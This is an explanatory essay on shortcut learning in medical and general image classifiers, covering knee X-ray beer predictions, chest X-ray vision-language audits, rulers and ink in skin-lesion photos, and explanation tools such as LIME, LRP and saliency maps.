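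But the study doesn't establish exactly which cues the bean and beer networks used. The researchers, quoted in Health Imaging, say that a network's ability to learn a variable doesn't mean it uses that variable for another task, and that "this merely establishes potential". Ocean State Media states that the AI ultimately used race, gender, location and scanner, which may be true but goes further than the researchers did.

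### What the headlines did with it

The researchers trained the networks to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays, and the predictions were moderately good. Yet Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* and the headline on Dartmouth's own press release all present the study as a story about a foolish machine.

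The paper's warning was about how people interpret such results. If the team had predicted something plausible, such as future heart disease, with an AUC of 0.73, many readers would have taken this as a sign that knees contain early evidence of heart disease, and somebody might have started looking for the mechanism. The mistake is obvious when the prediction is about beans. According to the paper, as quoted in Popular Science, the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". Hill said that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine. The news articles mostly explain this correctly below their headlines.

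ZME Science misreported the AUCs as "63% accuracy" and "73% accuracy", but AUC and accuracy are different measures. If 900 of 1,000 people drink beer, a program that answers "drinks beer" for everyone is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. The same article cites an unrelated 2021 review as its reference. Ocean State Media gives the number of X-rays as 5,000, while the other reports give more than 25,000. The smaller number may be a count of patients.

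A later medical paper, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), draws a different lesson from the bean result. It says the result should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding, shortly after warning that networks can find chance patterns in random numbers. However, the researchers who obtained the result had said it was not mere chance, and the association with the centre would presumably hold for new patients from the same centres. A person who understood X-rays perfectly and knew where each one came from could have made the same prediction.

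### Do current models still do this?

These three studies used old network designs, but newer work on similar networks has found much the same. In 2025, *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and measured how well convolutional networks still performed. The AUCs on chest X-rays were strong evidence that the networks could rely on irrelevant regions. Those on retinal photographs showed no sign of a shortcut in glaucoma detection, but the paper cautions that a network can use the right region and still rely on the wrong feature within it.

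Large pretrained models can spread shortcuts in radiology too. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in such a model may turn up in every tool built on it. *RoentMod*, another 2026 paper, lists familiar causes: institutional markers, patients' age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

However, auditors can easily conclude that a model uses a shortcut when it doesn't. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that examines the lungs and ignores the markers. An auditor tests it at a hospital where one marker nearly always appears on X-rays with pneumonia. The model's answers will then correlate with the marker, and an auditor who looks only at correlations will report a shortcut that isn't there. In a test with simple coloured shapes, a correlational method of this kind correctly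 identified the direction of a misleading feature's effect only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for a method that used the model's internal workings.

Models that take both a picture and a written question can also get by without the picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then kept each question about a finding and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the correct answer was the same for the new patient, a system that used the image properly would keep its answer. If the correct answer was the opposite, it would change. The table gives the results for seven of the systems:

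| System | Input | Accuracy | Correct answers kept when the new patient has the same label | Correct answers changed when the new patient has the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
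| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2% (on 1,852 questions) | 82.3% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label changed. MedGemma-27B-text beat both without receiving any X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of every system that used both the image and the question. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, so those questions don't test whether a system can read an X-ray.

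The other three systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Some of this probably comes from relying on the question. But the RAD-DINO classifier, which received no question, also kept about 40% of its correct answers. A system that misreads many X-rays will also fail to change its answer when it should, so much of the rest may be ordinary error rather than a shortcut.

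In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The swaps also can't show which part of an X-ray a system uses. A model that relied only on chest tubes would change its answers whenever the presence of tubes matched the label, and the audit would count it as using the image.

Two other 2026 papers suggest the same. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the usual medical question sets overstates how much these models reason from the picture, and tries to improve that reasoning by training them on pairs of similar images with different labels. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) reports the result stated in its title.

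Lotfinia and colleagues audited only systems with publicly available weights, and the strongest commercial models may well do better. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which the most capable multimodal models answered questions about images they had never been given. The swap test requires only a system's answers and a supply of labelled X-rays, so a hospital could run it on a commercial model before buying.

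## Skin photographs: rulers and surgical ink

A photograph of skin can show that a doctor was suspicious of a mole, just as a chest tube on an X-ray shows that a doctor has already diagnosed a pneumothorax. Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them or mark it with purple ink, and a classifier can then use the ruler or the ink to predict cancer. The ruler example is better known, but the evidence about ink is much stronger.

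### What the Stanford researchers reported

The ruler story concerns a neural network that a Stanford University team described in *Nature* early in 2017. As Medical Xpress (2017) explained, a dermatologist usually examines a suspicious spot by eye and with a dermatoscope, a low-powered handheld microscope. A biopsy follows if the doctor is still unsure or thinks the spot is cancer. The Stanford team trained its network on about 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions (abnormal patches of skin). On a separate set of images with biopsy results, the network did as well as 21 dermatologists.

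Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, discussed rulers in an interview with The Daily Beast, apparently later the same year. According to the article, the network was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the picture included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that concern them. Novoa is quoted on the dermatologists' habit and on the general point that algorithms can learn biases, but the claim about the network is the reporter's paraphrase.

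The researchers put the claim in writing in a letter to a dermatology journal, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). Novoa was one of the five authors. In a passage on how much skin photographs vary, they write that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and explain that such images were more often malignant in their dataset. They don't say in the passage how many images had rulers, how large the effect was or how they noticed it.

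Two years later, Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis, from science-fiction to reality*, quoted Justin Ko of Stanford on the same problem. Ko was another of the letter's authors, and the quotation repeats the letter's wording, so it is not an independent third source.

No published test seems to have measured the effect in the 2017 network. Covering the rulers and running the network again would have measured it. Outsiders can't easily do this because the team released neither its training images nor its test images, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* complains. The claim is still credible because the researchers were admitting a fault in their own work, but the size of the tendency is unknown.

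### From a tendency to a ruler detector

Retellings have made the effect much larger. Alex (2023) quotes one in *AI and the ruler*. According to that retelling, the ruler was "the single most influential thing" the model looked for, and saliency maps revealed this. Alex traced the story to the 2018 letter and printed its passage about rulers, which contains neither detail.

*Ruler* (2024), a doctor's blog post about a conversation with high school students, describes researchers who discover that they have trained a "ruler detector", which labels a photograph "cancer" whenever it contains a ruler. The post also calls the network a "rules-based algorithm", although nobody wrote its rules by hand.

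A network that raises its estimate of the cancer risk a little when a ruler is present may still use detailed features of the lesion. A network that detected only rulers would miss every cancer photographed without one, so it could match 21 dermatologists only if rulers and cancer were very strongly correlated in the test images. Nobody has reported how strong that correlation was. The dermatologists also saw the rulers, and could have treated them as a sign of cancer too.

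### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of surgical ink experimentally in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images taken through dermatoscopes.

The researchers photographed 130 lesions, each with and without a mark in gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical skin markers. Of the lesions, 23 were melanomas (the most dangerous common skin cancer) and 107 were harmless moles. The researchers also cropped the pictures to remove the ink and leave mainly the lesion. The network then estimated the probability that each picture showed a melanoma.

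Two measures describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network catches, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it correctly passes as harmless. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Photographs | Melanomas caught, of 23 | Sensitivity | Harmless moles passed, of 107 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 95.7% | 90 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
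| With ink | 23 | 100% | 49 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 100% | 104 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the melanoma scores and increased false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the moles were the same with and without ink, a difference between patients or hospitals can't explain the change. The classifier also detected one more melanoma with the ink, but one case is too few to show that sensitivity improved.

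The AUC fell much less than the specificity because, as with the tissue slides scanned on different machines, it doesn't depend on the threshold for a warning. If doctors marked every lesion, the manufacturer could restore the specificity by raising the threshold. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, a higher threshold would risk missing unmarked melanomas.

The cropped pictures produced only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the uncropped pictures without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed surrounding skin and probably made the lesion fill more of the picture. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) mentions image-editing experiments in which skin classifiers learned to use the background skin, perhaps spuriously. Reliance on background skin might explain some of the 14 false alarms that cropping removed, though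 nobody tested this on Winkler's pictures.

The reason the network reacted to ink is also less certain than the reaction itself. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. Their heat maps linked the marks to the false alarms, but heat maps can't show how the network came to respond to the marks. Dermatologists treat some blue-grey colours inside a mole as a warning sign, so the network could conceivably have mistaken ink for pigment. In that case the failure would be more like the one caused by stray tissue on placenta slides than like a shortcut. Counting the marks on melanomas and on benign moles in the training images would help to decide between these explanations.

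### Is the doctor's suspicion a fair cue?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen lists both skin cases only as possible examples of dataset bias. Branwen suggests that the purple ink may be a proxy for human concern, and that a classifier should use it if that improves diagnosis in real cases. Winkler's comparison shows that ink changes the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the network does worse in practice. Branwen makes the same point about rulers by asking whether dermatologists will stop measuring worrisome lesions.

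A hypothetical example shows why this objection has some force. Suppose doctors at a clinic photograph 1,000 lesions, 100 of them cancers, and put a ruler beside 80 of the cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless lesions. Of the 260 lesions with rulers, 80 (31%) are cancers, compared with 20 (2.7%) of the 740 without. A classifier that ignored the rulers would therefore lose useful information.

Winkler's experiment also involved marking every harmless mole with ink, which no clinic would do. If doctors marked 100 of every 1,000 harmless moles, and the network behaved as it did in the experiment, it would raise about 197 false alarms, compared with 159 if none were marked. Its overall specificity would be about 80%, compared with 46% when every harmless mole was marked.

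But those 100 moles are the ones that worried the doctor, and the network would be wrong about 54 of them. Without the ink, it would have been wrong about 16. The ink therefore adds mistakes for the patients a doctor is most likely to want help with.

The objection is also weaker if the classifier's job is to inform the doctor. In Riboldi's article, the dermatologist Giuseppe Argenziano says that doctors should treat the machine "as a second opinion". A second opinion is much less useful if it depends on the first. In the invented clinic, doctors put rulers beside 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions, so their suspicion multiplies the odds of cancer by four, from 1:9 (10%) to 4:9 (31%). Suppose that the classifier only detects the ruler, and the doctor takes its warning as independent evidence of the same strength. The doctor multiplies by four again and gets 16:9, or 64%. The true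 chance is still 31%, and the doctor has counted the same suspicion twice.

Doctors may well make this mistake. According to Stanford University (2024), earlier studies found that whether clinicians follow an algorithm's advice depends partly on whether it agrees with their own diagnosis. If a classifier agrees because it has detected the doctor's ink, the agreement gives the doctor no reason to be more confident.

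### Photographs taken at home

Patients who photograph their own moles don't usually have a surgical marker, and few will think of using a ruler. A classifier trained on the invented clinic's photographs would have learned that a lesion without a ruler has a 2.7% chance of being cancer. If patients at home sent in the same mix of lesions, all without rulers, the true figure would be 10%, and the classifier would start from an estimate just over a quarter of that.

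For home use, a missing ruler is probably more dangerous than a stray one, because a classifier that associates rulers with melanoma may miss a fatal cancer in a photo without one. Most retellings focus on the false alarms a stray ruler can cause. Medical Xpress put the melanoma survival rate at around 97% when doctors find it early and about 14% in its latest stages.

The mix of patients matters within hospitals too. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that had to separate melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not. The researchers kept images with surgical marks, reasoning that the marks would probably do less harm than in Winkler's study because every lesion in their collection was a melanoma that needed removal. A mark showing only that a doctor found a lesion worrying would therefore be of little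 use to the network. They acknowledged, though, that doctors might have been more likely to mark the thicker melanomas, in which case the ink would again have been a cue.

### The trial that would decide it

Branwen proposes a field trial in which various hospitals use the network and researchers follow up every case to find out whether the lesion was malignant. If the network did considerably worse than it had in development, something would be wrong, possibly that it had been relying on the ink.

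This would reveal a cue that fails when the network moves to a hospital with different habits, but not a network that merely repeats what doctors think. In the invented clinic, a pure ruler detector has an AUC of 0.80. It would keep that score in every hospital where doctors used rulers the same way, so it would pass the trial without giving any doctor new information.

A better trial would measure what the network adds to the doctor's judgement. Doctors would photograph each lesion before and after adding a ruler or ink, and write down their own diagnosis. A computer would then choose at random which photograph the network received. The doctors would see the network's answer and make a final decision. Biopsies would settle the diagnosis for the lesions they removed, and follow-up visits would catch any melanomas among those they left.

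Branwen would be right about clinics if doctors who received answers based on marked photographs found more melanomas, or removed fewer harmless moles without missing more melanomas. If they removed more harmless moles and found no more melanomas, the network's response to ink would be a fault even in clinics. A third group of lesions, for which doctors got no answer from the network, would show whether the network helped at all. The trial would have to be large, because if 2% of the lesions were melanomas, 5,000 lesions would include only about 100 melanomas, divided among three groups. Home use would need a separate trial, with photographs taken by patients.

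Stanford Medicine describes a partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to launch large prospective trials of skin cancer AI. If the researchers recorded which lesions had marks and kept photographs taken before the marking, those trials could help answer the question.

### Removing the marks, or using them properly

Winkler and colleagues recommend the simplest remedy, which is to keep ink out of pictures meant for a network. Old training images still contain marks, however. *Skin Deep Unlearning* tested two methods that make a network "unlearn" such cues during training. Methods of this kind typically add a small second network, trained to detect a ruler or ink from the first network's internal numbers. The training program adjusts the first network until the second can no longer detect the mark. The study found that this could reasonably reduce the bias from both rulers and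 ink, but it can only remove cues that somebody has already identified.

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington used generative AI to look for cues that nobody had listed, much as DeGrave and colleagues had done with COVID-19 X-rays. According to Stanford HAI, they produced thousands of altered pictures of lesions that a particular classifier scored as more benign or more malignant. People with medical knowledge could then examine what had changed.

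Newer networks are more accurate, but their overall scores don't show how ink or rulers affect their answers. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* reports that, on difficult, realistic cases, the large pretrained model PanDerm got 72.2% right, an older kind of network 56.7%, and dermatologists with more than ten years' experience 74.2%. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the ink and rulers removed to find out whether these marks contributed to any of the scores.

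*GraphDerm* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adds artificial rulers to images from a large public collection. Its developers knew exactly which pixels belonged to each inserted ruler, so they could use the images to train networks to outline the lesion and the ruler. A separate small network uses the repeating pattern of the ruler's marks to estimate how many pixels make up a millimetre. If marks one millimetre apart are 20 pixels apart in the picture, a mole 120 pixels wide is six millimetres across. The system uses this scale to calculate properties such as the lesion's area and perimeter, which it combines with the image, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's location on the body.

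This uses the ruler as the dermatologist intended, to measure the mole. Unlike the mole's size, the ruler's presence is evidence of what the doctor thought rather than of the mole itself. *GraphDerm* didn't test for bias, and a network that can measure with a ruler could still treat the ruler's presence as a sign of cancer. But if developers add artificial rulers to images of benign and malignant lesions equally often, those rulers give the network no reason to associate rulers with cancer.

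## Wolves in snow and horses with a watermark: finding shortcuts with explanation tools

A saliency map led Dietterich's group to the bubbles in its insect photographs. Many other tools also try to show what a classifier used to reach an answer, and the best-known demonstration of one involves wolves and huskies. In the usual telling, researchers trained a network to tell the two animals apart and later found that it was detecting snow. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives this version in the instructions for a user study, where most of the wolf pictures "happened to include snowy scenes".

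In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin picked the training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", they write, to find out whether people could tell that something was wrong with it.

### What the students noticed

The classifier was a logistic regression trained on only 20 pictures. It added up weighted features of a picture and turned the total into a probability. The features came from an early layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained on other pictures. Early layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges and colours, so the classifier had little chance of recognising a wolf by its shape. On another 60 pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

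Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten pictures, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right on eight pictures and wrong on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the parts the classifier had used, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

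| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since at least 13 more students named the snow. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and asking people the same questions again suggests to them that their first answers missed something. Snow is also easy to spot. Twelve students had named it before seeing any explanation, although all of them suggested other patterns too.

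Researchers have also retold the experiment loosely. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, say it showed that an Inception model relied on snow, although Inception only supplied the features. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives it as an example of spurious correlations in popular datasets and tasks, but Ribeiro and colleagues assembled the dataset themselves.

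Their paper does contain a shortcut that nobody planted, in text instead of pictures. A classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of the held-out posts right. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them in the atheism class. On websites about the same two subjects, it got 57.3% right.

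### How LIME finds the snow

The explanations came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of a classifier, only its answers.

The program first divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's answer for every copy. Then it fits a simple model in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

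*g* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Here *z*₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and *w*₁ is that patch's weight. The program chooses the weights that make the following sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ *π* (*f* − *g*)²

*f* is the classifier's actual output for a copy, and *π* is larger for copies that look more like the original. LIME then shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

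Imagine a picture with just two patches, the snow and the animal, and a classifier that gives these probabilities of "wolf":

| Snow | Animal | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.85 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.20 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.15 |

The model *g* = 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four rows exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow. A real picture has many more patches, and 30 patches give over a billion combinations, so LIME tests only a random sample. Even so, explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016.

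The fitted model describes the classifier only for pictures close to the original, and no simple sum will match the classifier well if its behaviour there is complicated. The presence or absence of patches also can't explain a cue that belongs to the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A tank detector that relied on a photograph's overall brightness would be similarly hard to explain.

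### The tag on the horse pictures

A real shortcut turned up in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that recognised the collection's 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that computes a weighted sum of statistics about small patterns of edges in the whole picture and in several parts of it.

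The network and the older Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. The network was well ahead across all 20 classes, with 72.1% against 60.0%, so the Fisher vector classifier seemed unusually good at horses.

To see what each was using, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's final score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

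*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

*z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, and *k* runs over all the inputs of unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 9 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 6 and 3. The total is still 9. Each layer preserves the total in this way, so the pixel values add up to the original score. The result is a heat map of the picture, called a relevance map.

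The network's maps picked out horses and riders. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps picked out the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag was in the training and test pictures alike. (The group had compared the same two types of classifier before. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, extended the method to Fisher vectors and looked for flaws in the data, and the 2019 paper cites them for the tag.)

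Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are much better evidence than a map alone, though the published ones are individual examples. The researchers also compared whole groups of test pictures, and the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

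Their conclusion that this classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world seems too strong. The tag alone could have identified only about a fifth of the horses, so the classifier must have used other cues for the rest. According to its maps, these included riders, the hurdles at horse shows and the horses themselves. It also used a shortcut for boats, recognising them mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

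The comparison also can't show that neural networks in general are less prone to such shortcuts. This network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with its own pictures of zebras and sorrel horses. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the 2012 version of PASCAL VOC, but trained the other classifier on the 2007 version. Any of these differences might explain why the network ignored the tag.

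### Sorting the maps into groups

Looking at relevance maps one by one is impractical for thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps automatically. It shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid and links it to the few maps that resemble it most. Maps that reflect the same strategy should end up in the same cluster.

To count the clusters, the program writes the links as a matrix *W*, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for the rest. It puts each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix, *D*, then calculates the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. For example, six maps that form two separate triangles give 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A single link between the triangles raises the second zero to about 0.44, which is still small enough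 to suggest two groups. The researchers used a rescaled version of *L*. A person then looks at a few maps from each cluster.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment.

It also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips along the edges by repeating the outermost pixels. Aeroplane pictures often had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the smooth blue strips. Its answers changed a lot when the researchers filled the strips differently. They had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut.

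SpRAy has not worked as well in harder tests. The April 2026 *Reproducibility study* used it with very little data and cues that almost always matched the label, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. That isn't surprising, because if only a handful of horse pictures lack the tag, they may be too few to form their own cluster.

### Cues that a map can miss

The simplest way to make a map is occlusion, which means covering one square of the picture at a time and seeing how much the answer changes. This can fail if a cue extends over several squares. Suppose that a watermark covers two squares and that either half is enough for the classifier to answer "cat" with a probability of 0.9. Covering either half alone leaves the probability at 0.9. It drops, say to 0.1, only when both halves are covered at once. Because occlusion covers only one square at a time,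 the map shows no effect from the watermark. LIME covers patches in combination. If it gave all four versions of this picture equal weight, it would assign 0.4 to each half and highlight both.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from December 2022, demonstrates this with a classifier that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark. Occlusion revealed the watermark when the squares were large but not when they were smaller.

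Many saliency maps use gradients instead. The gradient measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score, and a program can calculate it for all the pixels at once. In the Google PAIR experiments, gradient maps usually revealed the watermark when every cat in the training set had one. When only half the cats did, the classifier still labeled many unmarked cats as dogs, but few of the maps for those mistakes highlighted the empty corner. Saliency maps are poor at showing that something is missing. The article adds that some of these mistakes may have come from poor training rather than the missing watermark.

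How much this matters depends on the kind of map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained with a small white marker in the corner of every picture of a car. It scored 98% on marked test pictures and 63% on clean ones. A gradient map peaked on the marker in 96% of marked pictures and on the empty corner in 56% of clean ones. For Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from a late layer of the network, the figures were 100% and 92%.

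A saliency map can't show which property of a highlighted area the classifier uses. One of the Google PAIR classifiers told cats from dogs by the colour of their fur, but its maps highlighted faces and bodies, as a reliable classifier's maps would.

### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

Engineers most need help when they don't yet suspect a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation tools for this situation on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of a single class. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to pictures from other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

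They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted cue, using a similarity score in which unrelated pictures get nearly 0 and identical ones get 1. These are the scores for dog photographs with the tag added:

| Type of map | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
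| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it. The difference was clearer for the hand X-rays, where scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. But the false alarms were still substantial, which is a good reason to edit the picture after a map highlights a cue, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag.

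The researchers also looked at maps for pictures without the tag, since an engineer may not have any others. They conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to the problem, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four types of map, the faulty and normal models' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer who has one model can't compare it with a normal one, and wouldn't know which differences mattered. All the methods worked poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers were testing for it.

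Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has chosen, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. The median ratings were:

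| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations were of some use. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and it probably wouldn't stop a hospital from installing a faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

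Other researchers later used huskies and wolves in a stricter test than Ribeiro and colleagues did. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied a biased classifier's answers with explanations, then had to predict its answers for new pictures without them. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the classifier was wrong on half of the new pictures, so participants couldn't do well by assuming it was always right. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly, but none of the methods did in a second task that used a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. *VisionLogic* (2025) used the same kind of test. In one comparison, the best explanation method scored 0.98, on a scale where 1 is the result for people who had no explanation.

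These results fit the students' success in 2016. Explanations can help people recognise a cue as visible and familiar as snow, particularly if the pictures include a husky in snow that the classifier got wrong. They are much less reliable for a cue that people wouldn't think of or can't easily see.

### Models trained without labels

Many pretrained models learned from pictures without class labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) extended relevance maps to such models. These models give no answer such as "horse" to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between two pictures instead. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The researchers traced that sum back to pairs of regions, one in each picture.

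They began with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images and their captions, and used it to build a COVID-19 classifier from the same two sources that DeGrave and colleagues had combined. The classifier got 88.6% right, averaged over the two classes. On pictures from the GitHub collection alone, it got 75.2% right and wrongly labelled 40% of the negative cases as COVID-19, though that is only 10 of 25 test pictures. Similarity maps for two pairs of positive X-rays showed that PubMedCLIP had matched them by the writing on the pictures.

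The ordinary CLIP model did the same with garbage trucks, matching two of them by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every test picture of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the trucks themselves, but in fish photographs they responded to the people.

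Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in the picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both.

They found another kind of shortcut in a program that checks manufactured goods for defects by comparing each new picture with pictures of faultless products. The program relied partly on fine pixel-level noise. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed the noise away, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures beforehand largely solved the problem. Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020)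 had already found them in every defect-finding model it examined.

### Programs that search for shortcuts

Newer methods try to reduce how much people have to inspect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) continues the work on groups of shortcuts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a wrong answer to the training picture that did most to cause it and marks the responsible pixels in that picture. If a classifier labels a ship as a dog because of a coloured patch, the method should mark the patch on a training picture of a dog, where an engineer could remove it.

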